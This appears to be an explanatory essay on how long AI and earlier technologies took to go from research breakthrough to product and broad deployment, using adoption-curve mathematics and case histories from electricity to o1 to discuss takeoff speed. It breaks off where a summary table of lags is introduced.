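# Lags between AI research breakthroughs and broad deployment, and what they imply for takeoff

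## What counts as a breakthrough, a product and broad deployment

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, and some take decades to change an economy. Economists have studied this delay since the 1930s, when Joseph Schumpeter distinguished three stages: invention, the first demonstration that something can work; innovation, its first commercial use; and diffusion, its spread. Arnulf Grübler, a scholar of technological change, illustrates the stages with nuclear power. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed that people could control a fission reaction. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began to generate commercial power sixteen years later. Roughly forty years after that, more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20 percent of US electricity.

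Many economists class artificial intelligence, like electricity and the computer, as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most sectors use and that prompts further inventions in them. AI capabilities have advanced very quickly since 2012, but people and firms can be slow to adopt them. Estimates of the lag between an advance and its adoption vary widely, partly because researchers measure it between different events.

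### From published method to effect on output

Lags are usually measured from a breakthrough, which is the published method or result chosen as the starting point. The product lag is the time from that publication to the first product the public can use. The first users, mostly enthusiasts and specialists, arrive almost at once. Broad deployment comes later, when a stated share of the people or firms that could use the product do so. The adoption lag is the time from the first product to that point, and a figure for it means little unless its author states the share.

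Deep use, as distinct from common use, depends on how much of their work people do with a technology rather than how many people have tried it. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a finding that 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI, and an estimate that this came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. An effect on output, visible in productivity or growth statistics, tends to come last, because firms must first make complementary investments in new processes, skills, data and equipment. Measured productivity may stay flat or dip while they do so and rise afterwards, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

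Dating these events takes judgement. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare AI with earlier technologies by dating a breakthrough, a first usable product and a "mass standard" for each. For computing they choose the microprocessor (1971), the first mass-market personal computers (1977) and the IBM PC (1981). For AI they choose AlexNet, a neural network that outdid older methods at recognising images (2012), OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 (2019) and ChatGPT (2022). On these dates, the product lag is about six years for both computing and AI, compared with fourteen for electricity, and the mass standard follows the product by about four years.

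Other dates are just as defensible. AlexNet classified photographs and GPT-2 wrote text, so the six-year lag spans two rather different lines of work. GPT-2 was also a model for programmers to run, not a consumer service, and counting ChatGPT as the first real product gives a lag of ten years. For electricity, Esposito and Zhang count Edison's Pearl Street power station of 1882 as part of the breakthrough and the Niagara transmission line of 1896 as the first usable product, although Pearl Street had customers from the year it opened. The choice of dates also affects comparisons of adoption. Their figure of 45 percent of employed US adults using generative AI at work, for the second quarter of 2026, comes seven years after GPT-2 but only three and a half after ChatGPT.

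### Two ways of cutting up the path

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor start from the classic theory of how innovations spread. They split its development half into invention and innovation, and its diffusion half into early adoption and adaptation. For each of the four stages, Narayanan's slides give an example, a way to measure it and some limits on its speed.

| Stage | Example | Measure | Limits on speed |
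|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding of researchers onto the same ideas |
| Innovation: products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare work with and without the tool | The last stretch of engineering; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
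| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

In a conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan described a future in which software firms generate software for a particular company, team or person instead of selling one program to thousands of clients. Clients would no longer have to fit their work to the program. He expects that change to take decades, for reasons that have little to do with how fast models improve, and he calls adaptation the most time-consuming of the four steps.

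The stages overlap. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, stresses that early stages depend on feedback from later ones, so a technology may go through the sequence many times. Sources use "diffusion" for different stages. It covers the last two in Narayanan's slides, only the third in his conversation with O'Reilly, and only the fourth in *Lab vs. Life*.

"Deployment" is harder to define. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that deployment is not the same as diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but how many of them use it, for how long and for what are separate questions. In the sense that matters for the economy, broad deployment therefore requires at least common use, and for most purposes deep use.

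In August 2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, divided the path differently and estimated how long each stage takes. He estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take much longer. Hype moves faster. By his account, San Francisco's buses carried no advertisements for "AI agents" in mid-2025, and about a year later almost every AI advertisement on them was for agents. At-scale deployment, from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption, typically takes twenty years or more, even for software, which costs nothing to copy. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale.

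Brooks draws these numbers from experience and illustrates them with cases, but not all of the cases span the interval he names. Linux, the free version of the Unix operating system, fits his twenty years well if the count starts with its creation in 1991 and ends when Microsoft adopted it in 2012. Counting from the creation of Unix in 1969 would make the wait 43 years. His account of self-driving cars opens in 1987 with a talk about a test car on a freeway near Munich. That car was a research demonstration, so much of the four decades since then went to research and engineering and cannot count as slow adoption. His figure of sixty years of research behind today's language models is right only if the count starts around 1960, when the now-standard artificial neuron took shape, but his own chronology begins in 1943.

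The two schemes differ most in how they treat the product. Narayanan and Kapoor make product development a separate stage, because a model that does well on tests may still fail too often for anyone to rely on it. Brooks measures research time up to the laboratory demonstration and deployment time from when a well-engineered product exists, so he gives no figure for the work in between. He also counts the long years before a method works at all and gives a time scale for public excitement, neither of which Narayanan and Kapoor include.

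They also divide the later years differently, Brooks by size (first a mass of users, then a changed economy) and Narayanan and Kapoor by who has to change. An individual can learn a new tool alone, while changes to institutions and laws often need many parties to act together. At a law firm, for example, every lawyer might use a chatbot daily while fees, staffing and court procedure remain as they were. A country full of such firms would have completed mass adoption on Brooks's scales but would still be in early adoption on Narayanan and Kapoor's, with the slowest stage ahead of it.

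### The adoption curve

The share of people using a technology often follows an S-shaped path over time: a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

S(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t, measured in years. The midpoint m is the time when that share reaches one half, the growth rate k sets how steep the curve is, and e is about 2.718. The curve follows from assuming that new adoption at any moment is proportional both to the share who already have the technology and to the share who do not, so S changes at the rate k × S × (1 − S). Growth peaks in the middle because there are few users to spread the technology at the start and few people left to adopt it at the end.

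Intervals on the curve are easy to calculate because it hides a straight line. Divide the adopters by those still to adopt, take the natural logarithm, and the result is

ln(S / (1 − S)) = k(t − m)

which rises by k every year. At 10 percent adoption the ratio of adopters to the rest is 1/9, and at 90 percent it is 9. The logarithm therefore has to climb from −ln 9 to ln 9, a distance of 2 × ln 9, or ln 81, which is about 4.39. The time from 10 to 90 percent is ln(81)/k. With k = 0.5 a year, that comes to about 8.8 years.

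One could also choose endpoints other than 10 and 90 percent. The table changes only the endpoints, keeping the same technology and a k of 0.5.

| From | To | Formula | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | ln(3)/k | 2.2 |
| 10% | 50% | ln(9)/k | 4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | ln(81)/k | 8.8 |
| 1% | 50% | ln(99)/k | 9.2 |
| 1% | 95% | ln(1881)/k | 15.1 |

Two analysts can therefore report lags of two and fifteen years and both be correct. The curve also has no natural starting point, because it never reaches zero. Measuring a lag "from the first product" means guessing how small the first group of users was. With k = 0.5, starting at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent adds 4.6 years to the lag.

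The ceiling on adoption also causes confusion. *Rate of adoption*, a short note on the mathematics, gives a more general version of the curve, which is multiplied by K, the proportion of users who will ever adopt. If only 60 percent of firms will ever want a technology, the midpoint comes when 30 percent have it. Nobody knows K while adoption is still climbing, and curves fitted to early data tend to underestimate it.

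Even with an agreed pair of percentages, we still have to decide what to count. A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, which makes the lag look negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the chart captures curious early users, and that two months is too short for people to even begin changing how they work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes a similar position among those who expect slow diffusion, that the benchmark should be deep economic integration rather than user sign-ups. A logistic curve can describe either quantity, but the midpoints may be very different.

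### Takeoff

In writing on the future of AI, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from limited to very large capability or effect. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and stops at 100 percent. His full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capability takeoff, which is how fast AI's capabilities improve around human level, from impact takeoff, which is how fast AI's actual effects on the world increase around that level. One of his measures of impact takeoff is the time world economic growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent a year. Such endpoints are fairly arbitrary, as he concedes, and so are those used to measure adoption.

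The two overlap slightly, because Davidson's measure of capability allows for a modest amount of adaptation, though not for longer delays. In his definition, "readily" means that organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes a task requires, and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority.

Those delays connect capability takeoff to impact takeoff, but a long lag does not by itself make impact takeoff slow. Suppose AI passes one capability threshold in year 0 and a higher one in year 6. If the effects of each take eight years to appear, they arrive in years 8 and 14, still six years apart. If the more capable system takes only three years to spread, the effects arrive in years 8 and 9, and a six-year capability takeoff produces a one-year impact takeoff. If heavier regulation means it takes twenty years, the effects are eighteen years apart.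 Davidson describes both adoption delays that shrink as AI improves and barriers that take decades to come down.

The lag also differs between users. A company that builds a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, can use it for its own research before releasing it, while the product lag continues for everyone else.

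## How long earlier technologies took to spread

### Electricity in factories

By 1990, firms had spent heavily on computers with little effect on productivity. That year, the economic historian Paul David argued in "The Dynamo and the Computer" that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. He reported that only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting around 1900, two decades after Edison's light bulb, and that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats these figures.

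Factory layout explains much of the delay in electrification. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs that layout from engineers' accounts. Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or even the factory.

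The first factories to electrify, from about 1883, replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now use cheap water power from upriver, but work on the factory floor did not change.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. A department could switch off its machines when it did not need them, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so even a 25 percent saving on fuel cut total costs by less than 1 percent.

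The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. The energy savings alone made it only slightly attractive. Each motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. But without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes across the ceiling and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, so they probably overstate the gains at the average factory.

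Engineers knew this in 1901, but the gains took another two decades to appear. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. Tearing one down to save on shafts was not worth the money, so firms added motors to the equipment they had. Electricity from utilities also became much cheaper only after 1914–17, and the investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new plants around unit drive. Manufacturing output relative to inputs of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, but it grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. The growth rate rose in 13 of 14 industry groups.

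Electric motors drove under 5 percent of American factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, just over 50 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. They already drove half of it when the productivity surge began. A logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 figures has a growth rate k of about 0.14 a year, so the climb from 10 to 90 percent would take roughly 30 years.

David and Wright warn against crediting the productivity surge to electricity alone. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a new reason to get more from each worker just as the new factories made it possible. Electricity's effects therefore took a long time partly because they depended on a change in the labour market that had little to do with motors.

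### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, a cross between inbred lines, yielded more than ordinary corn, and farmers could switch to it without rebuilding anything. Breeders had a workable method by about 1918, and large commercial sales began in the early 1930s. Over the next 25 years, the seed spread through the Corn Belt and then the rest of the United States.

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a separate logistic curve to adoption in each state and crop-reporting district. He summarized the differences between areas with three numbers: when adoption began, how steeply it rose and the ceiling it approached. He attributed differences in steepness and ceiling largely to how much farmers stood to gain from switching. He attributed late starts to suppliers, since breeders had to develop hybrids suited to each area and seed companies had to decide that the area was worth entering.

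Alabama farmers planted hybrid corn much later than Iowa farmers, but for part of that time they may have had no suitable seed to buy. A national adoption curve makes them look hesitant because it combines farmers' delay in adopting hybrids with the wait for suitable seed, which each region went through separately.

### Two centuries of technologies in many countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. An earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. In that version, differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation in lags, while differences between countries explained only 18 percent.

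They did not look up when each technology arrived. They inferred it from how its use grew afterwards, with a model in which a country gains a lot from the first versions of a technology it adopts and less from each later one. In simplified form,

ln(use) = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ the year of invention and D the lag. The constants b and c govern growth, and a reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. Take an invention from 1900. By 1950, a country with a lag of 10 years has used it for 40 years, and a country with a lag of 40 has used it for 10. The last term then grows by c/40 a year in the first country and c/10 in the second, four times as fast. How sharply growth is slowing therefore gives away how long ago the technology arrived.

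Comin and Hobijn's "adoption lag", D, ends when a country starts to use a technology, perhaps long before most people there have it, so "arrival lag" would be a clearer name. The average lag overstates the wait in the richest countries because it includes many poor ones. The method gave plausible and precise estimates for only two thirds of the 1,278 pairs of technology and country.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average arrival lag of 41 years, with averages for individual technologies ranging from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 119 years for steam and motor ships.

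The method also separates when a technology arrives from how intensively it is used. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that arrival lags in poor and rich countries had converged over two centuries, while intensity of use had diverged (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?*, 2018). Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that intensity of use does not follow the familiar S-shaped logistic curve.

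### The 17 years in medicine

Health researchers often state that evidence takes 17 years to reach medical practice. They usually cite Balas and Boren's 2000 review, *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. For nine procedures, including mammography and flu vaccination, Balas and Boren divided the then-current rate of use by the number of years since a landmark trial. The average was 3.2 percentage points a year, so use would take 15.6 years to rise from zero to 50 percent. They subtracted 6.3 years, the minimum time for evidence to reach reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3 years to put it into practice. Adding this to the times that other studies had found for earlier stages gave about 17 years.

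The 15.6-year estimate is weak evidence for a fixed lag. It assumes that nobody used a procedure before its landmark trial and that use then rose by the same amount each year, and its 50 percent threshold is arbitrary. The nine procedures also vary widely. By the same calculation, mammography would take about 11 years to reach 50 percent use and flu vaccination about 26. The estimate comes from averaging the nine yearly rates, and averaging the nine waits instead gives roughly 20 years.

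Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, also found that one of the stages in the sum had a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range raises the total to as much as 23 years. They reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research, and only one measured the delay all the way to implementation. Two other estimates also came to 17 years, but *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) points out that the three cover different, though overlapping, parts of the process, so their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm the figure.

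Researchers still repeat the 17-year figure anyway. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, looked at 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited Balas and Boren, and found that 77 of them repeated it. The lag also depends on which discovery it is measured from, even for an apparent counterexample like COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first ones within a year of the publication of the virus's genome, but the research behind them went back decades.

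### Computers

Computers are the closest precedent for AI. In a July 2026 research note, Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs used data that follow many industries over many years to measure how long computers took to raise productivity. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peng found a modest drag on productivity for the first four years and statistically significant gains only after eight. The effect peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year twelve.

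Peng gives three reasons for the delay. Components such as semiconductors stayed expensive through the 1980s. Many applications, above all the internet, were worth little until enough people used them. The largest obstacle was reorganisation. Each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and new ways of working, and firms did not increase spending on the last of these until the mid-1990s. The industries that gained most were those that invested most in redesigning work, rather than the earliest or biggest buyers of hardware.

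Lichtenberg equates ChatGPT's launch in 2022 with the PC's in 1981 and concludes that gains from AI would arrive around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034. That takes the comparison too far. On the same timeline, the effect of computers should have peaked in 1993, but Lichtenberg also reports that the national productivity trend stayed flat until the late 1990s, some 15 years after the PC's launch. With the same lag, AI would begin to lift the national trend around 2037. One likely reason for the delay with computers is that industries invested at different times, so national statistics lagged behind the typical industry.

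### Have lags been getting shorter?

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival has probably shortened. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies arrived sooner after invention throughout the two centuries they studied, so the trend began long before digital technology. In the data of Fink and colleagues, the lag falls by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, halving roughly every 60 years. In advanced economies, it halves about once a century.

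Some of this decline may be an illusion, because a technology invented in 1983 cannot yet have a lag of 100 years, and countries it has not yet reached are missing from the data.

For technologies invented after 1990, Fink and colleagues report that the lag fell much faster, by 5.7 percent a year, enough to halve it every 12 years. But this estimate rests on only three technologies, successive generations of mobile network. The table compares them with the green technologies in the same study.

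| Technology | Starting event | Measure of use | Average lag, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Bell Labs makes a silicon cell, 1954 | Electricity generated | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | Cars in the national fleet | 37 |
| Wind power | First reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978 | Electricity generated | 23 |
| 2G | Commercial launch in Finland, 1991 | People within network coverage | 8 |
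| 3G | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | People within network coverage | 7 |
| 4G | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | People within network coverage | 2 |

The lag for mobile networks is measured from the first sale, so it leaves out the years of development that are included for solar power and electric cars. It ends when the network became available, whether or not people used it. Cellphones as a whole, which the study dates from 1973, had an average lag of 14 years. The choice of starting date matters just as much for electric cars. Their lag of 37 years puts their arrival in 2010, which is also when the study's data on them begin. Starting from the first modern mass-market models, sold around then, would leave almost no lag, while starting from the electric cars on sale around 1900 would make it about 110 years.

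Evidence that deep use comes sooner is much thinner. Comin and Mestieri measured how intensively poor countries use a technology relative to rich ones, which can't be used to work out how long the rich ones took to reach deep use. Electricity and computers allow a rough comparison. About 36 years passed between the first electric motors in factories and the productivity surge that began in 1919. The computer productivity surge of the mid-1990s came about 15 years after the 1981 PC, 25 years after the 1971 microprocessor, and 45 years after the first commercial computers of the early 1950s. Depending on the starting point, the lag for computers was between less than half as long as the lag for electricity and a quarter longer.

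Even recent lags can be long when measured from the original research. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives an example from robotics. In 1985, he and two researchers in Toulouse independently published a way for a robot to correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited, and the method took about thirty years to start becoming practical. Lags may well be shortening for products that run on equipment people already own, but these measurements do not show that the whole path from first paper to deep use has sped up.

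### Does AI belong with these technologies?

Factories gained little from electric motors until managers rearranged the work, and offices gained little from computers until firms did the same. The case for including AI with these technologies is that it also needs workers with new skills and firms willing to change their procedures. According to Goldman data reported by Lichtenberg, investment in AI hardware is rising faster than investment in computer hardware did at the same stage, but spending on reorganisation appears to be growing more slowly than it did in the 1990s. Official statistics may miss some of that spending.

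But several of the earlier causes of delay apply less to AI. Factory owners had to wait for power stations and for their buildings to wear out, and early computer buyers had to pay for costly machines and wait for a useful network. People can reach an AI model through the phones, computers and internet connections they already have. Breeders had to develop hybrid corn separately for each area, but copying a model is nearly free, so a company can offer an improved one to all its customers at once, provided somebody has built the computing capacity to run it.

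Software could already be copied cheaply in the 1980s and 1990s, yet firms still took years to reorganise around their computers, so the ease of copying AI models is less of a break with the past than it seems. Fitting a model to one company's records and procedures is also somewhat like breeding corn for one district.

A larger difference is that AI can help with its own installation. An electric motor could not draw up a new factory plan, but an AI model can write the software that connects it to a firm's databases, draft new procedures and teach staff to use them. If this work makes up most of the $1.70 that firms had to spend for every dollar of computer hardware, the old lags could greatly overestimate how long AI will take to spread, and AI's lag should shrink further as models improve. If most of the delay comes from managers, staff and customers having to agree on who does what, AI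 can prepare the options, but people will still have to reach that agreement.

A single historical average is therefore a poor guide to AI. Comin and Hobijn's figure of 45 years mostly measures how long technologies took to reach countries, and AI services can cross borders almost at once. The eight to fifteen years that computers took to raise productivity are a better starting point, because they include reorganisation and leave out most of the wait for new buildings and power lines. But this range comes from one technology, with electricity as the main comparison, and David (1989) stressed in *Computer And Dynamo* that such transitions are contingent and path-dependent.

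## From published paper to first product in machine learning

The eight to fifteen years that computers took to raise productivity are counted from when the machines were already on sale, so they exclude the product lag, the time from published paper to first product. Machine learning is a good field for measuring this lag because researchers usually post dated papers online and companies announce their launches. Speech recognition took at least fifteen years to get from a 1975 thesis to general dictation software. For well-known methods since 2009, the lag is mostly two to three years, although choosing a different defensible starting date can change a two-year lag to seven or twenty years.

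### Speech recognition

Dictation software descends from a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. James Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, treated speech as a hidden Markov process. The speaker passes through a sequence of states, roughly the successive sounds of the words, which the computer cannot observe. It has only the recording, and each state produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. The program searches for the sequence of states most likely to have produced the recording. For each moment t and each state j, it stores the probability of the best path that ends there:

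γ(t, j) = max over i of [ γ(t − 1, i) × P(i → j) × P(sound at t | i → j) ]

P(i → j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and the last term is the probability of the recorded sound given that move. Each step needs only the values stored at the previous moment, so the program can cover every sentence the grammar allows without listing them.

Baker tested his speech recognizer on 102 utterances from five tasks, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words. It got 49 percent of the utterances and 83 percent of the words right, but it was very slow. By his formula, processing took (20.9 + 0.067 × N) times as long as the utterance, where N is the number of states. The largest task had 2,356 states, so processing took about 179 times as long as the utterance, or nearly nine minutes for three seconds of speech.

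Baker and his wife Janet, also a speech researcher, then joined IBM. Their program for a 1,000-word vocabulary needed about an hour of mainframe time per sentence, according to MIT Technology Review's *Enter the Dragon* (1998). If the sentence lasted five seconds, keeping up with the speaker would have required a computer 720 times as fast, or about nine and a half doublings. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, which Baker co-wrote, assumes that computing per dollar doubles every 12 to 18 months, so those doublings would take roughly 10 to 14 years, and the computer would still cost as much as a mainframe.

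Computing was one obstacle, and caution at IBM was another. The Bakers wanted to try simpler products on real users, but IBM's managers thought this premature. The couple left in 1979 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. At IBM, *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) described a system that worked in real time on a personal computer with special signal processors, but speakers had to pause after every word. DragonDictate, which Dragon introduced in 1990, had the same limitation. People could not dictate to a desktop computer at a normal pace until Dragon's NaturallySpeaking shipped in June 1997 at about $700. IBM's rival product followed in August at $99.

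The first general dictation program therefore came 15 years after Baker's thesis, and the first one that ordinary users liked came 22 years after it. According to the account Baker co-wrote, Dragon succeeded because of simplified algorithms that made better use of affordable computers, rather than radically new ones.

Neural networks reached speech recognition much faster, at least on one choice of dates. For decades, commercial systems had combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, a statistical description of how each speech sound varies. In December 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton of the University of Toronto presented a workshop paper, *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, showing that a deep neural network, meaning one with many layers, could replace the Gaussian mixtures. They trained the network on recordings of 462 speakers and tested it on 24 others. It got 23.0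 percent of phones (single speech sounds) wrong, compared with 24.4 percent for the best earlier method.

That was a small improvement on a small dataset, a long way from transcribing ordinary speech. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury recalled in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that training was so slow, even on graphics chips, that researchers could not run enough experiments to learn which parts of the method mattered. Over the next few years, researchers found that the method also worked for large vocabularies and left the search for the most likely words largely unchanged. A company with a working recogniser could therefore replace one component and keep the rest.

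George Dahl, one of the three Toronto researchers, began an internship at Microsoft in June 2010, and his colleagues there later scaled the method up to thousands of hours of recordings. On 14 June 2012, two and a half years after the workshop, Microsoft added it to MAVIS, a service for searching audio and video. Knies (2012), in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, called this the first commercial product with deep-network speech recognition and reported 10 to 20 percent fewer errors. Less than two months later, Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, announced that Google had put a neural network into voice recognition on Android phones.

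The lag is much longer if it is measured from an earlier date. Vanhoucke traces neural speech recognition to the late 1980s and says a "20-year dry-spell" followed. During those years, conventional models were more accurate than neural networks on large vocabularies because of improvements in training, as Microsoft's Dong Yu explained in Microsoft Research's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*. Measuring from the 1989 paper that Vanhoucke cites gives a lag of 23 years, but that includes two decades in which companies were right not to switch.

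### Photo search and translation

AlexNet, from the same Toronto group, won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in October 2012 with an error rate of about 16 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. It is a convolutional network, which detects simple patterns such as edges by passing small filters across an image, then combines those patterns layer by layer into larger shapes. Just over seven months later, on 23 May 2013, Google (2013) announced that people could search their own photos by content without labelling them first.

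*Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes how Google did it. Its engineers trained similar networks, found that these had twice the average precision of other approaches, and bought the rights to the technology. The competition had 1,000 categories. Google drew up about 2,000 from popular photo labels, used 5,000 training images for each instead of 1,000, and launched with the 1,100 most precise categories. The training images came from the web, where a picture of a flower tends to show only the flower, but the network also worked well on messier personal photos. If it hadn't, Google would probably have needed another dataset and more time.

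Several conditions made this unusually quick. Google already had software for training large networks, computers to run them on billions of images, and users with photos to search. Mistakes also did little harm. Mistaking a donkey for a dog, as the system sometimes did, hardly matters in a photo album, but a similar error by a self-driving car or a medical system could be serious.

Translation took longer. Early neural translators compressed a whole sentence into one internal state before writing the translation, and they translated long sentences poorly. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio posted a paper that added attention. As the network writes each word, it calculates how relevant each part of the original sentence is and draws mostly on the relevant parts.

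Google's engineers started a year later, in September 2015, and expected to need three years, according to slides from a talk at IWSLT (2017), a workshop on spoken-language translation. They had their first results on production data in February 2016 and launched Chinese-to-English translation that September. Eight languages followed in November. The slides give the actual time to launch as 13.5 months.

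Much of that work went into making the method practical. Neural translation took a lot of computing power to train and run, and most systems handled rare words badly. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) describes an attempt to solve these problems. Le and Schuster announced the result on 27 September 2016 in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. Scientific American reported that, by Google's count, the new system made around 60 percent fewer errors than the old one.

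The lag from the attention paper to Google Translate was two years, but Google may not have been first. The Chinese search company Baidu has said it put neural translation into its service in 2015, which would cut the lag to about a year or less.

### Transformers, diffusion models and reasoning

*Attention Is All You Need*, published in June 2017 by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the result of the one before. The transformer relies on attention alone and processes all the words of a text in parallel during training, which suits modern chips. The researchers tested it mainly on translation, and their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

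The transformer needed a way to learn from unlabelled text before it could be useful for much else. In October 2018 Google researchers published BERT, which learns by predicting words hidden from it. Google began using BERT in its search engine in October 2019, two years and four months after the transformer paper, initially for about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Users got better results from the same search box. TabNine, a less famous code-completion product, had begun offering suggestions from a version of GPT-2 slightly earlier, in July 2019.

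GitHub's Copilot, which writes code as a programmer types, opened to invited users in June 2021, four years after the transformer paper. It depended on much larger models and on further training with public code. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, nearly five and a half years after the paper, and gained users very quickly. OpenAI had already been selling programmers access to large language models for more than two years, but that product had lacked training from human feedback, which made the models better at following instructions, and a free web page where anyone could type a question.

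Companies' willingness to release models also affected these dates. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version until November, citing the risk of misuse. The model already worked, so the delay is a poor measure of engineering time.

Diffusion models generate images by reversing the gradual addition of noise. During training, a program mixes an image with random noise:

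noisy image = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is almost intact when a is close to 1 and almost gone when a is close to 0. A network learns to estimate the noise at every level in between. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues published the basic idea behind diffusion models in March 2015. Rival methods produced sharper pictures at the time, and few researchers pursued the idea. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training, mainly by having the network predict the noise added to an image, and produced images competitive with those from the best alternatives. Making one picture still took a thousand steps, and users could not describe what they wanted in words. Over the next two years researchers let users guide the images with text and reduced the computation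 needed by running the process on compressed images.

OpenAI opened its DALL-E 2 image generator to selected users in April 2022. Google presented a comparable model, Imagen, in May but declined to release it, citing possible misuse and social bias in its training data. Midjourney, from a small independent laboratory, opened to the public in July, and Stable Diffusion, which people could download and run themselves, followed in August. The lag to Midjourney's public launch is seven years and four months from the 2015 paper, or two years and one month from the 2020 paper.

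For reasoning, the starting point is chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published in January 2022. The user shows a language model a few problems with worked solutions, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. In the final version of the paper, Google's largest model solved 57 percent of grade-school maths problems with this technique, up from 18 percent without it. The technique required no new software, so anyone with access to a large model could use it at once, and in that sense it had no product lag.

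But prompting alone could not make the reasoning steps reliable. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning and correct its own mistakes. The model also used far more computing for each answer. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, against 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI released o1 in preview in September 2024, two years and eight months after Wei's paper on chain-of-thought prompting. That paper is only a substitute starting point for measuring the lag, because OpenAI did not publish o1's training method in full and outsiders cannot date the advance that mattered most.

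### Which date starts the clock?

The table gives one main lag for each case and at least one alternative.

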